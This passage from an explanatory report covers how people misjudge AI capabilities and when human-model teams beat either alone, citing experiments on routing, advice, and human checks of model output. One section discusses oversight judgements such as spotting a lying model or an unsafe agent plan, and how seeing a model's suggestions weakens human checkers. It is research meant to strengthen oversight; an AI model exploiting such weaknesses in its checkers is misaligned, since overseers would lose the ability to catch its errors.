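People also revised their estimates as the student analogy predicts. After seeing ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem, they reconsidered their estimate for another. If the first problem was 50 points harder, a success raised that estimate by about eight points more, and a failure lowered it by about four points less.

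People are sometimes right to expect that what is hard for them will also be hard for an AI system. Of the grid puzzles described earlier, the newer set took people longer, and AI systems also scored lower on it. Human difficulty is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar system, but it does harm when people keep to it after the system's results show otherwise.

In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants decided 60 times whether a person or an AI system should solve a problem, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Leaving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to AI would give an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for AI alone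 and 10.1 for people alone.

For 59 participants, the AI system was named Morgan, had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human references. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave both kinds of problem to the AI system and 55% chose the best division. In the black-box group, 15% gave it both kinds and 73% chose the best division.

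The 309 people in an earlier sample were also less likely to give every problem to the black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best division. Many seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so for the second sample the researchers labelled each problem as grade-school or high-school level. The benefit of a less human-like presentation may therefore depend on knowing which problems people find hard.

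### Projecting one's own choices

When a decision has no right answer, such as how much risk to take with one's savings, people tend to expect an AI system to choose what they would choose themselves. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made economic choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing it and playing against others. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

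In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also tended to expect GPT-4o to share their own preferences, such as a preference for caution. Because they made different predictions about the same choice, they couldn't all have been right, however human-like GPT-4o was.

He and colleagues describe both tendencies in one formula. A person whose own choice would be a, in a population whose average choice is ā, expects the AI system to choose

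ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb

where b is the real difference between the system's choice and the human average. If ρ is 0 and r is 1, the prediction is exactly right. A larger ρ moves the prediction towards the person's own choice, and a smaller r means the person underestimates how far the system differs from people in general.

People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, but they predicted other people more accurately. People with more AI experience did not project less or predict GPT-4o more accurately. This suggests that ordinary use doesn't correct the error, although the study compared existing users rather than training anyone.

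Researchers can also overestimate how closely models resemble people. Some use language models to simulate participants in psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's on the tested questions, these researchers may expect human-like answers on related questions too. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

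### The jagged frontier

Two tasks that look equally hard to a professional may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *jagged frontier* for the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm.

Researchers studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks that the researchers had judged to be within the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. The others worked on a business problem that required combining figures with evidence from interviews. The researchers had chosen it because they thought GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. In each half, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

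On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On the business problem they did worse:

| Business problem | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The 19% loss in the published summary is the difference in percentage points between the consultants without AI and the other two groups combined. The introduction to prompts didn't protect people from this loss, though the gap between 71% and 60% could be due to chance. The last row is the most worrying because the answers became more coherent while fewer were correct. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have been wrong about where GPT-4 was useful.

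These results are about GPT-4 as it was in June 2023. According to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), they first appeared in a working paper that September and were published in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. A current model might well solve the business problem. The experiment included only one task outside GPT-4's range, which the researchers picked for that reason, so it doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks.

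Knowing which subjects a model is good at may not be enough to predict where it will succeed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' accuracy varied greatly even between different predictions from the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. A model may therefore predict one fact about a group of people well and another fact about the same group poorly.

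### Errors on easy tasks

If people judge AI the way they judge students, a failure on an easy task should damage their trust more than a failure on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that turned written instructions into diagrams.

Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to complicated ones with branches. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, someone who cares only about expected earnings does best by bidding 50 cents multiplied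 by the chance of success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of error mattered much less. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Before and after the experiment, participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be, for instance whether it made them more productive. The change in these ratings was more negative after easy errors (p = 0.036). But this was a secondary measure, the test was one-sided, and the questions were about AI in general rather than the diagram tool.

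Anthis and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily mind a jagged pattern of errors. They suggest that users' reactions may depend on how clearly they see the pattern and whether they expected it. A calculator is very unlike a person, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. In this experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams were as easy to notice as failures on the most complex ones.

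The bids may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest effect. A bid of 27 cents corresponds to a 54% chance of success, but those participants had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. Some may have been avoiding risk or doubting their own ability to write instructions. Two additional errors by the tool lowered bids by only two or three cents, and the result doesn't rule out an equally large effect from the errors being on easy tasks.

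Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment provides better evidence that strange errors put people off. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The researchers used pairs of answers that parents had rated as equally useless, where one mistake was more understandable than the other. For example, if someone asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer might explain where in the car to install the seat and the other might recommend a brand of baby food.

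Trust fell 75% more after the less understandable mistakes. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot, Dewey, and one to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen such mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, roughly 6 and 15 people, so the difference in actual use is uncertain. Dewey's answers were helpful about 95% of the time, according to the podcast Colloquy, so many of the people who rejected it gave up a generally useful tool.

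Surprising errors therefore reduce trust in some situations without destroying it. Nearly four in ten parents still chose the chatbot after seeing its oddest answers. The parents saw a few baffling replies with no visible pattern, while the people judging the diagram tool saw ten results that followed a simple pattern. This difference fits the idea that being unpredictable reduces trust more than being unlike people does, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

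### Updates that break a user's picture

A user who works with a model for long enough may learn where it fails. Researchers call a user's understanding of a system's strengths and weaknesses a *mental model*. This understanding can become wrong as soon as a developer replaces the system with a better one.

Imagine a clerk who uses a model to read 1,000 forms a week, of which 800 are printed and 200 are handwritten. The clerk has noticed that the model misreads only handwriting, and so checks every handwritten form and corrects any mistakes. Then an update arrives:

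| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Printed forms read correctly | 800 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Handwritten forms read correctly | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Errors left after the clerk's checks | 0 | 40 |

The new version makes half as many mistakes, but the clerk now misses 40 of them a week because they are in forms that didn't need checking before. This will continue until someone finds an error and works out which forms are affected.

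Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019 as a trade-off between an update's performance and its compatibility. A *compatible* update still gives the right answer wherever the old version did. An update that improved accuracy only on the handwritten forms would have been compatible, and the clerk would have had fewer corrections to make. Developers can check compatibility by running both versions on the same cases and listing those that only the old version gets right, since overall accuracy doesn't reveal them.

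An improvement to an AI system can also do harm without creating any new errors, if it leads people to rely on the system before it is good enough. He and colleagues show this with a theoretical model in which the harm from delegating a decision is the square of the system's bias. Suppose a person with typical preferences notices only half of the bias and would lose 5 units by making the decision personally. With a bias of 5, the harm from delegating appears to be 2.5², or 6.25, so the person doesn't delegate and loses 5. If an update reduces the bias to 4, the harm appears to be 2², or 4, so the person delegates, but the actual harm is 4², or 16.

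Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion about a worker who divides limited time between projects. If the worker overrates the AI system, a larger version can reduce the total amount of successful work, because the worker puts too little effort into each project. If the worker underrates it, the total still rises with the system's size, but more slowly.

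Both conclusions are mathematical and depend on assumptions about how people misjudge AI. They show that a better system can lead to worse results, but not how often it does. The clerk's problem is also different, because the clerk had judged the old version correctly. Measuring how common the clerk's problem is would require following real users before and after an update.

### Helping people predict better

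Experience alone may not correct people's expectations. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 randomised experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools but still believed afterwards that they had saved time. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants received clear feedback after each of their 60 decisions, and a third of those who worked with Morgan still delegated everything to it.

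Asking the model how well it will do isn't a reliable alternative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, though newer Claude models tended to be less so. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable. Their predictions for individual cases were more informative, because those close to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate.

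Changing what the user sees has had mixed results. The black-box presentation is the most promising method tested so far, but the evidence for it comes from one kind of task. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users saw an assistant with one function or three, with or without an explanation of its output. The extra functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but neither they nor the explanation reliably affected how intelligent people thought it was. Participants were not asked to predict its mistakes.

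Another approach is to show people failures chosen to reveal which kinds of input the model gets wrong. A random sample is inefficient because, if a model reads 90% of forms correctly, ten random forms have a 35% chance of including no failures. Someone training the clerk could instead show a neatly handwritten form that the old version misread next to a smudged printed form that it read correctly. This pair rules out the natural guess that the model fails on untidy forms and suggests that it fails on handwriting.

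Indirect evidence suggests this may work. People seem to revise their expectations more after failures than after successes, and the young children in the study of made-up categories learned best from pairs of pictures that isolated the relevant feature. But none of the experiments on people's expectations described here showed participants failures selected this way. Anthis and colleagues propose a related test that would give some participants an explicit description of the error pattern.

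Selected failures could also mislead someone who takes them for a random sample into thinking the model is much worse than it is. A learner in the number game likewise draws different conclusions depending on how the examples were chosen. The clerk should therefore also know the model's overall accuracy and that the examples are not typical.

A developer can test any of these methods by asking users to predict whether the model will succeed on new cases before they see the results. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure, because a user who always expects success will be right 90% of the time about a model that is 90% accurate. It is more useful to count how many of the model's failures users predicted, and how many of its successes they expected to be failures.

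## Dividing decisions between people and models

A user who can tell where a model will fail can keep those cases and give the model the rest. Suppose a model sorts photographs by texture and a person sorts them by shape. The person can correct the model on a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, and the model may help the person identify a patch of fur that has no outline. If both had learned the same rule, they would tend to fail on the same pictures and be unable to help each other.

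A model's *recoverable errors* are the cases it gets wrong and people get right. They set the limit on how much people can improve on the model's decisions, but a team benefits only if it can tell which cases they are.

### When a team does better than either member

*Complementarity* is the case in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the usual definition as

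L_team < min(L_person, L_model)

where each L is an average error over the same set of cases. If a person is right 80% of the time, a model 90% and the team 88%, the model has helped the person, but there is no complementarity because the model would have done better alone.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that the definition has limits. Nobody can apply it without knowing the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgement to follow for a current patient. A team can also meet it while doing badly, for instance by scoring 50% when its members score 40% and 45% alone. It also doesn't account for how much time the team spent.

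A stricter standard compares the team, on each case, with whichever member did better on that case. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team can never beat this standard by choosing between its members' answers. Choosing well is still enough to meet the usual definition of complementarity.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what choosing well requires. Suppose the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the model agree. Its result can then differ from the model's only where it takes the person's answer instead, so it beats the model if and only if

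model errors corrected > right model answers overturned

The team beats the person if the model is more accurate than the person on the cases the model decides. When the model is more accurate overall, a team that beats the model also beats the person, so the team only needs to be compared with the model.

### Correlated errors and knowing when one is right

Two partners' accuracies don't determine how many errors they can correct for each other. If a person errs in a share p of cases and a model in a share m, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in a share

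pm + ρ √(p(1 − p) m(1 − m))

If a person is 80% accurate and a model is 90% accurate, both are wrong in 2% + 12% × ρ of cases, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The model is wrong in 10% of cases, so its recoverable errors, the ones the person gets right, make up 8% − 12% × ρ of cases. That is 80 cases in 1,000 if the errors are independent, 50 if the correlation is 0.25, and none if it is about 0.67, because the person then misses everything the model misses.

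The team also has to recognise the recoverable errors, usually by looking at confidence. This depends on *metacognitive sensitivity*, the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong. If a model is 90% accurate and reports 90% confidence in every answer, its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help the team find the wrong 10%.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses rules that combine two partners' answers using only those answers and each partner's confidence. In their model, no such rule can beat the better partner once the partners' errors are correlated strongly enough. The possible gain also depends on the partners' metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. The proof assumes a particular statistical form for confidence and doesn't cover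 discussions in which the partners arrive at an answer neither had before.

People often don't know how good a model is at the task in front of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be sure of gaining from a model's numerical predictions. The person needs to believe that the predictions have at least some positive relation to the truth. If the model's errors are also negatively correlated with the person's, so that the model tends to predict too high when the person predicts too low, there is a way of using the model that guarantees an improvement. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate model or a less accurate person.

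Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and language-model errors in data from forecasting and social science. Asking a model to consider factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Their guarantee is weaker than complementarity because it compares the team with the person alone, not with the model alone.

### What teams achieve on average

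The usual baseline is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect is given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

Teams did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. That second comparison varied with the task and with who was better at it:

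| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The result for creating content isn't significantly different from zero, as it rests on only 34 effects, but it is significantly different from the result for deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI system can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

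In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people working with an AI system outscored it on the task they did better alone, but not on the task it did better. The system was 73% accurate on both tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. People's low starting score on the reviews may be another, simpler reason. The system's advice raised their scores by 14 points on the reviews, against 9 on the photographs, but that was not enough to catch up with the system.

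Most of these experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI that covers 420 papers as of October 2026, finds that teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI system alone, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI system (g = −0.35). These results give no support to the hope that the losses were fading. The studies from 2022 and 2023 had given some reason for that hope because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, they showed no overall effect in either direction.

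This update is less certain than its size suggests. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The earlier analysis also found a loss, even though the two analyses share hardly any studies.

Some of the loss may come from how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people had little chance to discover where the AI system was unreliable. When participants saw explanations of the AI system's answers but got no feedback, the average effect was −0.31. When they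 got both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, although the interval around that figure includes zero. None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

### A small gain across diverse tasks

An average over such varied experiments can't show where a team loses its potential gain. Two studies from 2026 collected human and model answers separately for the same items, which makes it possible to count the errors that a team could correct.

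In May, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online. The questions involved facts, long texts, difficult science and the detection of deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people 49.9%. People were right where the model erred on 8.9% of items. For 1,000 cases, these percentages give approximately:

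| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 410 | 279 |
| Model wrong | 89 | 222 |

A perfect way of choosing between the two answers would get 778 cases right, 89 more than the model. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried was right 69.3% of the time, which is about four more cases than the model. The study was much too small to show that a four-case difference is real.

*Routing* means deciding, case by case, whether the person or the model should answer. Suppose routing sends people 40 of the 89 recoverable errors, but also 36 cases that the model had right and people get wrong. The team then gets 689 + 40 − 36 = 693 cases right, 4 more than the model alone. The 40 and 36 are illustrative. The real numbers must have been smaller, because the rules in the study sent between 1% and 7% of the questions to people.

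Even a split of 40 to 36 requires a rule that chooses much better than chance. People are right in only 24% of the 368 cases where exactly one side is right, so a rule that handed those cases to people at random would lose about three right answers for each one it gained. GPT-5-mini's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers for a rule based on it to do much better. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

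### A larger opportunity in safety judgements

The people were 19 points less accurate than the model, which might explain this result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people and a model were nearly equal in accuracy. On 3,957 items from eight datasets, the majority answer of three online raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Many of the items ask for judgements that someone overseeing AI systems might have to make, such as whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe.

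People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy. Pairing Sonnet with another model instead of with people would offer less, because Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, while people's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's.

No method consistently came close to the ceiling. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each, they chose the rule that did best on the test items, which overstates how well the rules work. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone, though some combinations improved on it. The models' stated confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet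 and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among the human raters had an AUC of 0.64.

Neither study used specialists. A doctor or a security engineer might find more of a model's errors in their own field and know better which of their own answers to trust.

### Fixed division by type of task

The simplest arrangement is to assign each type of case to either people or a model in advance, as when a clerk reads handwritten forms and a model reads printed ones. Nobody has to decide who should handle each individual case, and people work without seeing the model's answers. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, leaving easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI system gave the best expected score.

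Assigning cases by type works only if the types match the pattern of errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, people beat the model on only one of the eight datasets used for routing, by 50 right answers to 49. Assigning each dataset to the better side would have produced only one more right answer than using the model alone. Within that dataset, people tended to notice social manipulation and the model tended to notice technical threats, but dividing cases that way requires someone to recognise which kind of threat each case contains. A model update can also change which cases each side handles better without anyone noticing.

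When a model divides a question between itself and people, it may leave out an important part. Xu and colleagues had the model break each question into parts and pass the uncertain ones to people. This produced no gain on questions about deception, because the model split conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and never included a part about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

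There is little direct evidence on fixed division, but it is mildly favourable. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested it, and their average effect size was g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues find better results where people and AI systems handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also differ from the rest in other respects.

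### Routing by confidence

A fixed division treats all handwritten forms alike, whereas routing can send a person only those that are hard for the model to read. The model then reads most of the forms, and people spend their time where it seems most useful. Evidence from medicine is encouraging. A 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues examined leaving some AI-assisted diagnoses to clinicians, and Ferrario and colleagues list it among the studies in which a team outperformed the AI system.

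Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. On the test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time, so giving all of those questions to people would have lowered the score. Sending people only the cases where the model has low confidence also misses the errors it makes with high confidence.

### Independent judgements combined afterwards

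A team can instead have the person and the model answer every case separately, then combine their answers. This keeps the two judgements independent and makes every disagreement visible. Berger and colleagues say the gains from statistically combining independent judgements are well documented.

When a person and a model err in opposite directions, averaging their numerical estimates cancels some of the error. If the right value is 100, the person's estimate is 80 and the model's is 110, the average of 95 is closer than either. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way, so the team still needs a rule for disagreements. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tried taking the more confident answer, with the modest results described above.

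This arrangement saves people no time, since they have to judge every case. It also leaves in place any errors that the person and the AI system share, and their agreement can make those errors look well supported. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who treats an AI system's signal as independent evidence double-counts the information they share and makes worse decisions as a result.

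Independent judgements from doctors and an AI tool can together contain more correct answers than either set alone. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of the bowel before seeing the answers of a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the tool 73%. Campagner and colleagues count at least one of the two as right in 87% of the judgements. That is ten percentage points more than the endoscopists achieved alone, but gaining all ten would require a rule that always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed.

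### Advice shown to the person

When the same endoscopists reconsidered after seeing the tool's answers, they got 80% right, so the advice gave them about a third of the possible gain. Showing people an AI system's advice is by far the most common arrangement in experiments. It lets them use information that the system lacks, and it leaves a person responsible for the decision.

It doesn't always help. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies, five of them with simulated AI systems, and found complementarity in three. One of the failures involved radiologists classifying knee injuries from MRI scans with a simulated system:

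| | Endoscopists | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before advice | 77% | 76% |
| AI system alone | 73% | 80% |
| Clinicians after advice | 80% | 77% |
| Own right answers kept when the AI system was wrong | 64% | 91% |
| Own wrong answers corrected when the AI system was right | 77% | 16% |

The AI system was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without complementarity. The clinicians fell short of it mainly by ignoring good advice. In each study, they kept at least 84% of their own right answers against wrong advice, but they rejected more of the useful corrections than they accepted. Campagner and colleagues call the AI system's lead a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it, but their counts point to the ignored advice instead.

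The procedure may have contributed to this, because the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice. People who have just written down an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### How advice removes independence

The online raters in Shi and colleagues' study erred in the opposite direction. In one condition they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, before giving their own. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden, to discourage raters from simply accepting its favourite. The reported percentages work out to these numbers per 1,000 items:

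| | No advice | Three suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Only people right | 127 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |
| Right with perfect selection | 780 | 724 |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were right on far fewer of the items that Sonnet got wrong (20.6% instead of 36.7%). The advice moved their answers towards the model's, which made them more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. A rule that later chooses between people's answers and the model's can't recover the corrections that people no longer make.

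Someone who sees 2 and 8 without a hint might think of "powers of two". Someone who first reads a model's suggestion that the rule is "even numbers" can check that it fits both examples, and may look no further. Their agreement is sincere but adds little evidence for the rule, because the model's suggestion shaped it. Offering alternatives doesn't necessarily prevent this. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time.

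The size of the effect is uncertain. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so the advice may not have caused the whole difference. They also took the model's right and wrong answers from a separate run, not from the suggestions raters saw. On two datasets, the model in that run could search the web, while the model giving advice could not.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version when people saw two suggested answers to the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The suggestions didn't make people worse at catching the model's errors on these questions, but most of the improvement came from people adopting answers the model already had right.

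### Checking a model's output

People who approve or reject a model's finished work see its answer before forming their own, so they may lose the independence that makes their check useful. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters recognised 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents when unassisted, but 81.2% when given three suggested answers. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so an overall score could have hidden the decline on unsafe ones.

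It also becomes harder for a checker to raise accuracy as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a checker catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 4% of its right answers. The checker corrects 30 errors and introduces 38 new ones. To raise this model's accuracy, the percentage of errors a checker catches must be more than 19 times the percentage of right answers they overturn. For a model that is 70% accurate, it must be more than about 2.3 times.

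The balance changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. If approving an unsafe plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, a checker who stops 30 unsafe plans but also rejects 38 safe ones is well worth having.

An organisation that relies on human checks should measure separately how many of the model's errors the checkers catch and how many of its right answers they overturn. Their rate of agreement with the model is a poor substitute, because it is high both when the model is good and when the checkers copy it. To estimate how much the model's output influences the checkers, the organisation could have people judge a sample of cases without seeing that output and compare their results with those of the usual checks.

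Several methods could protect that independence, though none has strong evidence yet. Checkers can record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, but the radiologists' results suggest that they may then disregard good advice. Checkers can also see evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence in this way. Berger and colleagues' analysis suggests that regular feedback on which answers were right could help checkers learn where the model fails. Tests of any of these methods should include answers in which the model was confident but wrong, because routing by confidence would keep those answers from the checkers.

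## Making people and models draw the same rule

Human checks catch a model's mistakes only after the model has learned a rule. People can prevent some of those mistakes by choosing examples that fit fewer unintended rules, and developers can prevent others by training models to generalise more like people. But that training may leave people and models less able to correct each other, because they would make more of the same mistakes.

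### Why someone chose these examples

Suppose a person wants a model to learn "multiples of 10" and shows it 30 and 80. Both numbers are also multiples of 5. If the model considers only these two rules, starts out finding them equally plausible, and checks only whether each fits the examples, it has no reason to prefer either.

A learner that also considers why the person chose 30 and 80 has a reason to prefer "multiples of 10" to "multiples of 5". Someone who meant "multiples of 5" would probably have included a number like 35, because two numbers ending in 0 give the wrong impression. Linguists call this inference *pragmatic*. A pragmatic listener considers what the speaker could have said but didn't, while a *literal* listener considers only whether the words are true.

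Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for the numbers from 1 to 100. A teacher who means "multiples of 10" has ten equally helpful numbers to choose from, so the chance of choosing 30 is 1/10. A teacher who means "multiples of 5" can choose from 20 numbers. The ten that end in 0 would make a literal listener 50% sure of the rule, and the ten that end in 5 would make the listener 100% sure. If the teacher chooses each number in proportion to how sure it would make the listener, the chance of choosing 30 is 0.5 / (10 × 0.5 + 10 × 1), or 1/30. One number ending in 0 therefore favours "multiples of 10" by 3 to 1, and two favour it by 9 to 1.

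| What the learner assumes about the examples | Belief in "multiples of 10" after 30 and 80 | After also hearing that 35 is not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that they fit the rule | 50% | 100% |
| They are random draws from the rule | 80% | 100% |
| A helpful teacher chose them | 90% | 100% |

The middle row is the size principle from Tenenbaum's model, since there are twice as many multiples of 5 as multiples of 10.

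Saying that 35 is not a member settles the question for every learner, but the person has to think of the unintended rule first, and there may be more than one. "Even numbers" fits 30 and 80 and excludes 35, so to rule out that rule, the person also has to say that 32 is not a member.

A pragmatic learner needs fewer examples, but only if the person chose them to be helpful. If someone copied 30 and 80 from the top of a spreadsheet, the absence of 35 may be an accident, and the learner will be too confident.

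### How people teach by example

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016, give a general formula for a teacher's choice:

P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d)^α / Σ P_learner(h | d′)^α

Here h is the rule, d is a set of examples, and the sum covers all the sets the teacher could have chosen. The number α is how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples. At 0 the teacher picks at random, at 1 the teacher chooses in proportion to the learner's belief, as in the calculation above, and at very large values the teacher always picks the best set. If the rule is "even numbers", random drawing with replacement would produce {2, 18, 202} and {2, 2, 2} equally often, but the first set is better because the second would probably suggest the rule "the number 2".

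A learner who expects such a teacher can reason backwards. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) gives the matching equation from work by Shafto and colleagues:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Each equation depends on the other, so one can start with a teacher who picks at random from the examples that fit the rule, then apply the two equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing. Shafto and colleagues found that the resulting strategy matched the way people teach.

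People also change their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from it. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for helping a partner work out which goal was right. Those helping a partner took the route that best distinguished the right goal from the other two on an average of 1.8 out of 3 occasions, compared with 1.05 for the other group, although that route was no shorter than the alternatives.

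In a second experiment, some tile colours lost players points and others were safe. People who were just playing took efficient paths, while those who were teaching wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them, which gained them nothing but showed that the colours were safe. An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour learned more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the players', even though it treated every path as ordinary play. A model is therefore likely to learn less from records of people doing their jobs than from demonstrations by people who know it will learn from them.

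### Programs that expect helpful examples

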